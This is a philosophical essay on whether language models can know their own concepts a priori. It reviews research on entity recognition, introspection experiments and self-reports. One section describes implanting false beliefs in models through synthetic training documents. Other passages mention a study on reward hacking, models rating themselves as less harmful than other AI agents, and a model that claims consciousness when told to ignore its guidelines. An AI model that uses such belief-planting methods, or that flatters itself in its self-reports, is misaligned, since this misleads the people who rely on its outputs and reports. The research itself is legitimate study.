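Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for signs that a model recognises a name. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into components that often have a recognisable meaning. One component responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

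When the researchers strengthened the component for unknown names, the smaller chat model refused to answer almost every question about unknown entities. When they strengthened the one for known names, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss.

The researchers define a known entity as one that the model can recall facts about, so these components do not detect whether something exists. The researchers also tested 283 titles of real songs released after the models' training data ended, and the components for unknown names tended to respond to them.

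Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, separated familiarity from existence more directly by testing four Polish models on the names of 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka measured how widely a model's internal activity was spread across its neurons. This measure distinguished famous athletes from obscure real ones with scores between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but scored only between 0.70 and 0.82 at distinguishing obscure real athletes from invented ones. Even these scores may be too high, because they come from the best of many layers, and in the study's main comparison, choosing the best layer could produce about 0.70 from randomly shuffled labels. Some of the remaining difference may come from how the invented names are spelled.

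Scores can be higher when the names are more obviously invented. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma 2 model about 50 real things and 50 invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, separated the two groups perfectly. But a simple measure of the name's input vector, taken before the network had processed it, sorted 83 per cent of the cases correctly. One part of the network also separated common real things from obscure real ones almost perfectly, so the signal seems to track how familiar something is to the model. The signal also did little to control the output, since the model made up answers to about 70 per cent of another set of questions about invented things.

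*Contrastive Projection* (2026) suggests what familiarity consists of. It compares a model's internal states for real and invented names and translates the difference into words. "Nikola Tesla" yields "alternating" (as in alternating current), while "Ludvig von Vogelkirche" yields only pieces of the name itself. Training the model on thousands of documents about Vogelkirche's inventions would presumably supply the missing associations, even though Vogelkirche would still not be real.

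Familiarity also makes a difference when none of the things are real. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, gave 21 models lists of statements about things that do not exist. Some statements came from well-known fiction, such as that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used new names, such as the city of Norminsk. The researchers then asked about real facts that the model had accepted without the list. The new names generally caused models to withdraw more of these facts than the familiar fiction did, often over half of them. Since the things in both kinds of list were unreal, unreality cannot explain the difference.

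Invented species are more like water than invented athletes are, because a species is a natural kind. *HalluLens* (2025) tests whether models treat non-existent animals, plants and bacteria as real. In a sample answer from its grading instructions, "Psychomyiella retortus" appears to be a species of caddisfly. This is a reasonable guess, since *Psychomyia* is a genus of caddisflies. *PhantomBench* (2026) also builds its invented terms from real ones. It blends "enteric" with "macromolecule" and replaces "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with the result to get "entermolecule chemistry". A name like this contains a partial description, so it is a poor substitute for "water", which is supposed to express a concept without parts. "Orvel" would be better, if the documents did not simply define it.

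### Implanting false claims

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, come closest to the orvel experiment. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, in formats such as news articles and textbooks. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They call the result belief and measure it by the model's behavior and internal states. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some earlier work of this kind, cautions that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs.

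The models mostly followed the implanted claims even in tasks that didn't ask about them directly, except for the most blatantly false claims. For example, to test the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, the researchers asked the models to write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Training on paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but the claims then had much less influence on indirect ones.

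Most of the claims also held up under questioning. The researchers told the models that their recent training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Longer reasoning made little difference to another model, Qwen3-32B, which changed its position partway through its reasoning at most a tenth of the time. The blatantly false claims held up less well. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

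Probes trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same probes also classified false claims as true when researchers merely put them in the prompt, and models often abandoned those prompted claims under pressure.

The researchers therefore devised a stricter test. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. Without the implanted truths as a control, a probe could succeed just by recognising that a claim was implanted.

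| Type of false claim | Example | Survived questioning (70B model) | Stricter probe detected it (8B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | Never |
| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
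| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Yes |

A successful probe does not show that the model rejects the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and they suspect the probe relied on this.

One of the 24 claims, about "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring" (FBA), is fairly close to an invented kind. FBA is a supposed unconscious tendency of traders to choose prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The documents attributed its discovery to a fictional Dr Elena Marconi. When the researchers asked the trained model to improve a trading algorithm, it proposed building "FBA models" and cited Marconi's research. A model can evidently use an empty technical term as fluently as Priestley used "phlogiston". But the documents defined the term by what the tendency was supposed to do, so this case has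 the same limitation as phlogiston.

Implanting claims this way does not always have the effect researchers want. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The training was meant to stop the model from becoming more generally misaligned if it later learned to hack rewards, but it did not. The implanted claim was about what counts as good behaviour, so the result may not carry over to claims about liquids.

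### Labels and accidents

Slocum and colleagues tested whether labelling training documents as false stops a model from believing them. They added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In one version, the notice called it a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The notices weakened belief only in the blatantly false claims, although the models could recognise that the documents were untrustworthy when asked directly. A model may therefore treat something as real even though every document about it was labelled as false. However, training on conversations in which the model was told to *pretend* that a claim was true did prevent it from adopting the claim.

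A researcher in Sweden, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, tried something similar on the open web with an invented eye condition, "bixonimania". According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two research reports online in early 2024. At least one report included the sentence "This entire paper is made up". By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says this demonstrates how training data shape a model. But only a few months had passed, and chatbots that search the web could have found the posts without being trained on them.

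There is better evidence that models learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names no technique, in training. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to scans of two papers from the 1950s, in which software had joined words from neighbouring columns. It later appeared in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. Given snippets of the original papers, GPT-3 consistently completed them with the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Nobody introduced the phrase as a name for anything, though the Iranian authors presumably meant scanning electron microscopy, which is real. A model can also complete text with the phrase without treating it as the name of a kind.

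### What a model could conclude

For the most plausible claims, the researchers found little difference between a model's answers about implanted falsehoods and its answers about truths, and they could not tell the two apart with a linear probe. We should expect this for events after the training data ended, since the model has learned little that bears on them. I expect the same result for a chemically plausible liquid like orvel, though nobody can be sure without running the experiment. If so, a model's sense that it has a genuine kind concept, or whatever in it corresponds to such a sense, would not distinguish orvel from water. That sense might still be some evidence that water exists, because most liquids that people describe at length do exist. But the model would be inferring this from the reliability of people's writing, and could not learn it by reflecting on its concept.

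A model can sometimes recognize that a claim is invented, and it matters how it does so. The inverse cube law is hard to implant because it conflicts with much of what the model has learned about physics. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to a false claim was a good predictor of how well they could implant it. A model might reject orvel in the same way if its supposed boiling point made no chemical sense. This would be empirical reasoning, like Lavoisier's case against phlogiston, even though other people made the observations and the model only learned the results in training. A suspicious writing style is also empirical evidence, but about the documents rather than the liquid.

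A probe's success also does not show that the model itself can use the difference the probe detects. Whether the model can do so is a question about introspection.

An externalist could reply, as Boghossian would, that "orvel" expresses no concept, so the model has no true premise about its own thoughts from which to deduce that orvel exists. But if the model treats the two words alike, it cannot tell by reflection that "water" does express a concept. The weaker dependence premise for text-only models avoids this problem because it does not require the liquid to exist. Whoever invented orvel had concepts of liquids, molecules and taste, so a model trained on the resulting documents could correctly conclude that its data descend from thinkers with suitable concepts. It could conclude the same about water, so it could not use this conclusion to work out which of the two liquids exists.

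## Whether a language model has special access to its own states

In a model's version of McKinsey's argument, the self-knowledge premise is "I have the concept of water". A model could output this sentence and be right without having learned anything about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a model accurately describes itself as a "transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own network. If the model's claim to have the concept of water also comes from training rather than inspection, the model has nothing corresponding to Oscar's armchair knowledge of his own thoughts.

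### What counts as special access

Researchers disagree about which self-reports count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count any accurate report of an internal state if the state helped to cause the report. Their example is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks tokens from the probabilities the model assigns. When they asked Google's Gemini to estimate its own temperature, it correctly answered that the temperature was low, on the grounds that its recent responses had been consistent and not very creative. The temperature had helped to cause this estimate through its effect on the text.

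Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, she can report correctly that she has a fever, and the fever helped to cause her report. But she has not introspected, since anybody could have read the thermometer. On their definition, a model introspects only if its way of finding out about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Four GPT and Gemini models failed this test. When the researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported that their sampling temperature was high, whatever it was. They were also no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's.

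A self-report shows special access only if it draws on internal information that an outside observer with the same public evidence would not have. Researchers usually call this privileged access, but it is closer to what Byrne calls peculiar access, the kind McKinsey's argument requires.

This criterion is hard to apply directly to the self-knowledge premise. Anyone who chats briefly with a modern model can tell that it has the concept of water, if any model has concepts at all. The model could not be more accurate about this than that person, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal special access even if the model had it. Researchers have therefore tested models on facts that vary from one model to another, or put a state into the network that the text does not reveal.

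### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own behaviour, such as what the second character of their response to a given prompt would be. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first one. If a model's predictions rested only on these training examples, the other model should have done equally well. But Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did, at 49.4 per cent against 36.6 per cent.

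The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second character of its output, a model would first compute the word it would have produced, such as "Fuji", and then read off the "u" in a later layer. This would explain why the models could not predict features of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Without the fine-tuning, they did little better than if they had always guessed the most common answer.

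Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation would be a form of privileged access. They deny that it would be introspection in the strong sense, because the network would not need to represent its own states *as* states. But McKinsey's argument doesn't require introspection in the strong sense. On Byrne's account of self-knowledge, people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. If Oscar finds out that he believes water is wet by thinking about water, he still does so without investigating his environment.

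A more serious doubt is whether the comparison between models was fair. Two models with different training data may have different habits, and a model that predicts by its own habits will then do better on itself than on the other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this in a study of 21 open models, without fine-tuning them. They measured the probabilities each model assigned to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, and compared these with its answers when asked which was better English. If a model has special access, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as one trained the same way from different random weights. A model's answers fitted another model's probabilities better when the two were more alike, but the model had no further advantage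 in predicting itself. A simpler task about which word comes next gave the same result.

This test is demanding because a model that can introspect would still have no advantage over an exact copy of itself. The copy could consult its own states and be right about the model's. But models that began with different random weights are not exact copies, so an advantage could have appeared. The study doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, who trained models in a different skill and then tested it. Fixed differences between models also don't easily explain why GPT-4o's predictions tracked changes in its behaviour.

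*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows how similarity between models can hide a model's special information about itself. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's. Over whole sets of questions, the other model's activity was usually just as useful. But on about four-fifths of the factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong, so a sign that one knew the answer was usually a sign that the other did too. On the questions where they differed, a model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics. The researchers think the advantage comes from each model retrieving its own stored facts. This is evidence that the network contains special information about itself, but a probe extracted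 that information, and the model may not be able to report it.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), the broadest study of what models report about themselves, covered nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure. It tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, giving 12 entries. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model behaved in a certain way in different situations, asked the model to predict those rates, and correlated the predictions with the measurements. They also asked the models about "capable AI agents in general".

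| Information given | Whose behaviour the question was about | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Exact test questions | The model itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test questions | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test questions | Other models, each answering about itself | +0.35 |

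The models did better with more information, but asking them about themselves did not help. It made their answers more flattering, as they estimated that they would behave harmfully about 15 percentage points less often than AI agents in general. Frontier models were no better at describing themselves than smaller ones. The researchers estimated that in some tests of whether agents follow policies, almost all of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model, so a model did have something to know about itself.

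These results are a good reason not to rely on a model's predictions of its own behavior. They matter less for the self-knowledge premise, which is about what concepts a model has or what it is thinking. Oscar could know that he is thinking that water is wet without knowing whether he would give in under pressure. Models may also report some dispositions more accurately than others. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that reports of trained-in preferences can become accurate without any training in self-report.

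### Injecting a concept

A more relevant test of the premise is to put a concept into a network's internal activity and ask the model whether it notices. Lindsey did this with Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey first needed a vector, a pattern of activity associated with a particular word. To get it, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded the activity in one layer just before the answer began, and subtracted the average activity for other words.

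In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and would do so on some trials, and asked whether it detected one. On the injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the activity in the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the layer's normal activity, v is the vector for the concept, and α is the strength of the injection. The question is the same on every trial, so an outsider who reads it cannot tell whether a concept was injected.

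With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one. The vectors also did not produce more affirmative answers to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making the model more inclined to answer yes.

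Even so, the method failed on most trials. In one, Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Some components in the layers soon after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later components that would otherwise push the model towards answering no. The base model, which has had only pretraining, lacks this circuit. It reported an injection on 42 per cent of trials without one, about as often as on trials with one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to distinguish the two kinds of trial first appeared during preference tuning.

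Other parts of the training seem to hide the ability. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity linked to refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. A model's denial that it notices anything is therefore poor evidence that its network has not detected a disturbance.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections specifically or only notice that something is unusual. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injection on these trials too. When the researchers gave them the option of answering that someone had manipulated the prompt, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. This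 suggests that the models respond to anything unusual. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey studied, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject anything into them.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) required models to report the position of an injection, if there was one. To succeed, a model must do more than detect that something is unusual. But it could locate an injection without identifying what the injection is about.

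*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can control their internal states. The researchers told models to output the same sentence on each of 50 turns and to maximise a score, without telling them that the score came from a probe of their internal activity. The probe measured, for example, how positive the sentiment was. Because the sentence was fixed, a model could raise the score only by changing its internal activity. Any effects were small and varied between models and datasets, and in one set of results the probe readings drifted upwards even when the researchers awarded scores at random. Li Ji-An and colleagues had earlier reported more success, but their models could choose what to write, and so could raise a score for morality by writing about kind deeds. A lack of control is only weak evidence against self-knowledge, since people who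 know that they are in pain often cannot stop it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that models can have privileged access for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably. That seems right about detecting a state, but McKinsey's argument requires more than detection, because a model that knows only that it is in some unusual state cannot deduce anything about water.

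### Knowing that the concept is of water

A model may detect that a state is present without correctly naming the concept involved. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts, including water. Qwen3 235B reported 54 per cent of injections at the best layer for detection, but named the right concept only 14 per cent of the time at the best layer for naming. About three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

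The model's wrong guesses were mostly common words for concrete things, whatever the researchers had injected. If it had partial access to the content of the injected state, we would expect its mistakes to be related to that content, such as "river" for "water". The wrong guesses also came early, about 12 words into the response, while correct names could take more than 40 words. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at most of the middle and later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is odd and names the concept by other means. A continuing injection makes the model more likely to output the word, so it can get the name right without having recognised the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports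 this separation, finding that detection and naming depend on largely different parts of the network.

Lindsey also injected random and reversed vectors, which represent no known concept. The model still sometimes reported a thought, and "water" was among the concepts it named. Lindsey suspects that the model made these names up. If so, a model can report thinking about water when the state it has detected has nothing to do with water.

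The word "I" in the premise also raises the question of whether a model can be mistaken about whose state it is reporting. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that genuine introspection rules out this mistake. Someone who feels a pain, for example, cannot wonder whether it is somebody else's. Zakharova thinks that models' self-reports allow the mistake because they rest on public text that could equally support a judgment about another system. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar confusion with injections, which are not public text. At many layers, Qwen answered yes as often when they asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. They therefore relied on the layers where Qwen said yes much less often about the other model. Even at one of these layers, Qwen reported 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

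Future models may well become much better at naming their states, but this would not show that they know their concept is of water rather than twin water. Lindsey's procedure would yield the same vector for "water" in the twin networks from Earth and Twin Earth, since their weights are identical. If researchers injected that vector into both networks, both would give the same report of a thought about "water", although only the Earth network would have the concept of water. Experiments like these compare a model's reports with its internal activity or behaviour, and the twin networks do not differ in either.

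Externalists such as Burge can reply that a self-ascription may inherit its content from the state it ascribes. Whatever makes the model's thought a thought about water would then also make its report a report about water, and the model, like Oscar, would not need to tell water from twin water. But the report would still have to draw on the thought it describes. When Claude outputs "water" after a random injection, the report is false if there was no thought about water, even though the word may still refer to water as usual. Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how far injection results apply to ordinary conversation, where a model's states arise from the text it is processing.

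## Whether a network's self-knowledge is a priori

Suppose a language model does know it is thinking about water. McKinsey's argument also requires it to know this a priori, in the debate's loose sense of knowing it without investigating the external world. That definition works well enough for Oscar, but it gives odd results for a network. If someone asks a chatbot which company made it, it will usually name the right one without searching the web or reading a document. By this definition, the chatbot knows the answer a priori, even though it can answer only because its training data contained the company's name.

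People have plenty of knowledge like this. A woman who knows that Paris is the capital of France doesn't need to look it up, but her knowledge isn't a priori, because she once read it or heard it from somebody.

McKinsey needs a sense of "a priori" in which Oscar can know his own thoughts a priori but can't know a priori that water exists. If a model knew a priori everything it could correctly state without new input, it would know a priori that water exists, because it could repeat this from its training text. It wouldn't have to deduce this from its concepts, and it wouldn't be absurd if it could. So to decide whether a model knows something a priori, we have to ask what its warrant rests on, including anything it received in training.

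*Conceptual and Linguistic Analysis* gives a stricter formula. Knowledge of what a concept covers is a priori if it needs no further empirical inquiry and depends on no earlier empirical inquiry beyond what the person needed to acquire the concept. By this formula, the chatbot's knowledge of its developer is not a priori, because the chatbot could have learned what the company is from news reports without learning that the company made it.

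### Needing experience without relying on it

Philosophers have long allowed that a claim can be known a priori even if learning its concepts takes experience. Boghossian and Peacocke, in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the a priori, trace this allowance to Leibniz. For example, someone may have to see colours to understand the claim that nothing is red and green all over, but may not need to cite anything she has seen to justify it.

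Boghossian and Peacocke distinguish between *enabling* and *evidential* roles for experience. Someone who learns a logical truth by reading a proof has to see the page, but this experience is only enabling, because it gives access to the proof and the proof justifies the belief. When someone spots the cellist Yo-Yo Ma across a restaurant, the visual experience is evidential, because it is part of the justification.

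They also distinguish three readings of "experience". If it means perception of the world beyond the thinker's body, "I am in pain" and "I am thinking about which city to visit" are both a priori. If it also includes perception of the body, only the second is. If it includes every conscious state, neither is. McKinsey's argument can use either of the first two readings.

None of these readings applies neatly to a network. If a network has no conscious experiences, nothing it knows is based on experience, so even "I was made by X" would be a priori. Information from outside the network, such as training data, rewards, prompts and search results, is a better substitute for experience.

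Burge's work on memory helps explain the status of such information once it is in the weights. *Content Preservation* (1993) discusses Descartes' worry that in a long deduction, we rely on memory for the earlier steps. Burge thinks we still know the conclusion a priori. As Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Burge regards memory here as "purely preservative", meaning that it keeps a belief available without adding to its justification. By the same reasoning, memory cannot turn an empirical belief into an a priori one. If a model's weights preserve something its developers told it, the model still relies on their testimony.

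Burge originally thought that perceiving other people's words could be purely preservative too, so that someone might know a theorem a priori because a mathematician had told her it was true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, Burge later extended this account to computer-aided proof, arguing in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that people can know a theorem a priori by relying on a computer's proof of it. The same reasoning might apply to a model that relies on a proof-checking program. But *Testimony and the Scope of the A Priori* reports that Burge withdrew the claims about testimony in 2013, which presumably removes the main support for extending the account to computers.

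### Objections to the distinction

The philosopher John Hawthorne doubts that the distinction between a priori and empirical knowledge is deep. Casullo, in *Articulating the A Priori–A Posteriori Distinction*, discusses Hawthorne's example of a student who learns some laws of nature from a teacher and later uses them to make a prediction. We could count the process behind the prediction as starting with the teacher, in which case the prediction rests on testimony, or as starting when the student retrieved the laws from memory, in which case the process involved no experience. Hawthorne sees no deep mistake in choosing the shorter process, which would make the student's knowledge a priori.

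Casullo replies with a variation in which an incompetent teacher happens to get one law right. The student retrieves it from memory in exactly the same way, but doesn't know that the resulting prediction is true. So we have to look at the longer process to decide whether the student knows the prediction is true, and we should also look at it to decide whether the knowledge is a priori.

This reply works for chatbots too. Suppose engineers fine-tune a model on old transcripts without checking whose chatbot produced them, and the transcripts happen to name the right company. The model would have the same weights and give the same answer as one whose engineers had checked, but its answer would be right only by accident.

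Hawthorne's doubts also come from externalism about content, which makes it hard to say when someone has finished learning a concept. If Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis before his doctor corrected him, he didn't need the correction to acquire it, even though the correction taught him what the word applies to. Learning a concept is even harder to separate from learning facts about the thing in a network's case. Pretraining uses the same objective for every token, and the sentences that teach a model what "water" means are mostly sentences about what water is like. A rough test is whether the model would still have had the concept if its developers had left a given sentence out of the training data.

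Williamson thinks that experience often plays a role that is neither enabling nor evidential. Casullo describes one of his examples, in which someone learns to judge lengths by eye, in inches and separately in centimetres. She imagines two marks nine inches apart and judges that they would be at least nineteen centimetres apart. She does not recall any past measurement or use a conversion rule, so experience is not evidence for her judgment in the usual way. But someone could understand both words and still be too poor a judge of length to know this, so experience did more than give her the concepts. It also calibrated her skill at judging lengths. *How Deep is the Distinction between A Priori and A Posteriori Knowledge?* describes this role as "more than purely enabling but less than strictly evidential".

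Casullo thinks that if the judgment about centimetres counted as a priori, too much else would too. People can also tell by imagination that marks nine inches apart are further apart than an ant's front and back legs, and that is clearly empirical knowledge. Casullo sees no comparable danger in calling the judgment about centimetres empirical. The objection is a bigger problem for networks, because training mostly leaves adjusted weights, which look more like a calibrated skill than stored evidence.

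In 1983 Philip Kitcher proposed a demanding test of whether a process gives someone an a priori warrant for a belief. A process of the same type must be able to produce the belief in any life that would have given that person the concepts involved. Whenever it does, it must warrant the belief, and the belief must be true. For a network, we can imagine different training runs instead of different lives.

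Casullo objects that Kitcher's own theory of warrant doesn't support such high standards, since it allows warranted beliefs to be false. Boghossian and Peacocke also think that an a priori warrant can be fallible and that empirical evidence can defeat it. So a belief that fails Kitcher's test may still be a priori. But the test is unusually practical for networks, because engineers can retrain a model on different data and see whether its answer changes.

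### How models come to describe themselves as AI

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced models' descriptions of themselves through training. The study used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have released versions saved during training. It covered 66 of these pretraining checkpoints and three later stages of OLMo 2's training, and collected about 90,000 continuations of its prompts. Šekrst also counted phrases in the training text:

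| Phrase (occurrences per billion tokens) | Pythia's pretraining text | Text similar to OLMo 2's pretraining text | OLMo 2's fine-tuning examples | OLMo 2's preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am a language model" | 0.00 | 0.03 | 41 | 146 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

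At the end of pretraining on four trillion tokens, OLMo 2 described itself as an AI in 1.8 per cent of its continuations. After fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion more tokens, it did so in 31 per cent. Before fine-tuning, it already mentioned chatbots in the third person in 29 per cent of its continuations. When it wrote as an AI in the first person, it was continuing a story about a chatbot 74 per cent of the time. The fine-tuning examples therefore taught it to describe itself as an AI, but it apparently didn't need them to learn what a chatbot is.

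The description also depended on the format of the prompt. When Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the finished model described itself as an AI 5.2 per cent of the time, down from 33.8 per cent. Asked plainly whether it was conscious, the model denied it in 23 of 25 answers, but it said it was conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines.

Šekrst proposes two conditions for treating a self-description as evidence of the state it reports. The Reference Condition requires "I" to refer to the system that produced the sentence. The Causation Condition requires the reported state to have helped cause the sentence. Šekrst concludes that reports from models with only pretraining fail the Reference Condition, and that nobody has shown that reports from fine-tuned models meet the Causation Condition. A trained denial of consciousness is therefore no better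 evidence than a trained claim to be conscious.

The largest model in the study had only 1.4 billion parameters, so much larger models may behave differently. The conditions seem reasonable for models of any size, and they don't disqualify a report just because the model learned its wording. People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, but what they say still varies with what they feel.

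### Four things a model might say

We can treat training as evidence, as concept learning, or as something like evolution. Evolution shaped human brains without giving anybody evidence, and it could have left people with true beliefs they never had to learn. Casullo notes that Hawthorne would say that someone born with a reliable mechanism for forming beliefs about some contingent matter has a priori knowledge of it. But we can't treat all of training like evolution in McKinsey's argument, because the model would then know a priori that water exists. How we should treat training depends on which knowledge claim we are assessing.

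Suppose a model proves, step by step in its output, a theorem that appears nowhere in its training data. It learned to reason from other people's proofs and from rewards for correct answers. If we treated those as its evidence for the theorem, we would have to say that hardly anybody knows a theorem a priori, because mathematicians learned from textbooks and marked homework.

Williamson (2024), in *Is the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction Superficial?*, describes a mathematician who writes down a long proof and checks it the next morning. She has to recognise on the page each step from "if A, then C" and "A" to "C". This is a perceptual skill that she probably calibrated through experience, and she would use the same skill if she went through the proof in her head. Williamson concludes only that the a priori/a posteriori distinction isn't very important, not that her knowledge is empirical.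 A model that reads back its own earlier steps is in much the same position as the mathematician.

The traditional answer is that training gave the model the concepts and skill it needed, and the proof supplies the warrant. That seems right if the model reaches its conclusion because of the proof. Treating training as evolution gives the same result. If another model recited the same theorem and proof from a textbook, its warrant would be testimony, even though the two outputs could be identical. In any case, the theorem isn't about the model, so it can't be the self-knowledge premise.

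**"I am a language model made by X."** It is natural to treat training as evidence for this sentence. X's engineers wrote or selected examples that name X because they were making the model, so the model produces the sentence partly because X made it. The model can therefore know that the sentence is true, just as people know where they were born because their parents told them.

A model's knowledge that company X made it is empirical, even if we treat the fine-tuning examples as concept learning. On that view, fine-tuning defines the character that the model calls "I", and being made by X is part of the definition. But X's engineers could have defined the character as a product of company Y, and X would still have made the network. The claim "I was made by X" also fails Kitcher's test, since a model trained on examples that name Y could have all the same concepts and would give a false answer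 by the same process. The comparison with evolution doesn't make the knowledge a priori either, because the model got the answer from text written by someone who already knew it.

Suppose that developers train a model on examples of choosing risky bets, none of which describes the model as a risk-taker, and it then outputs "I tend to take risks." The examples could serve as evidence for this claim, but the model may have kept only the tendency they produced and no record of the examples themselves. The model didn't need them to learn the concept of risk either, since a cautious model can understand what a risk is.

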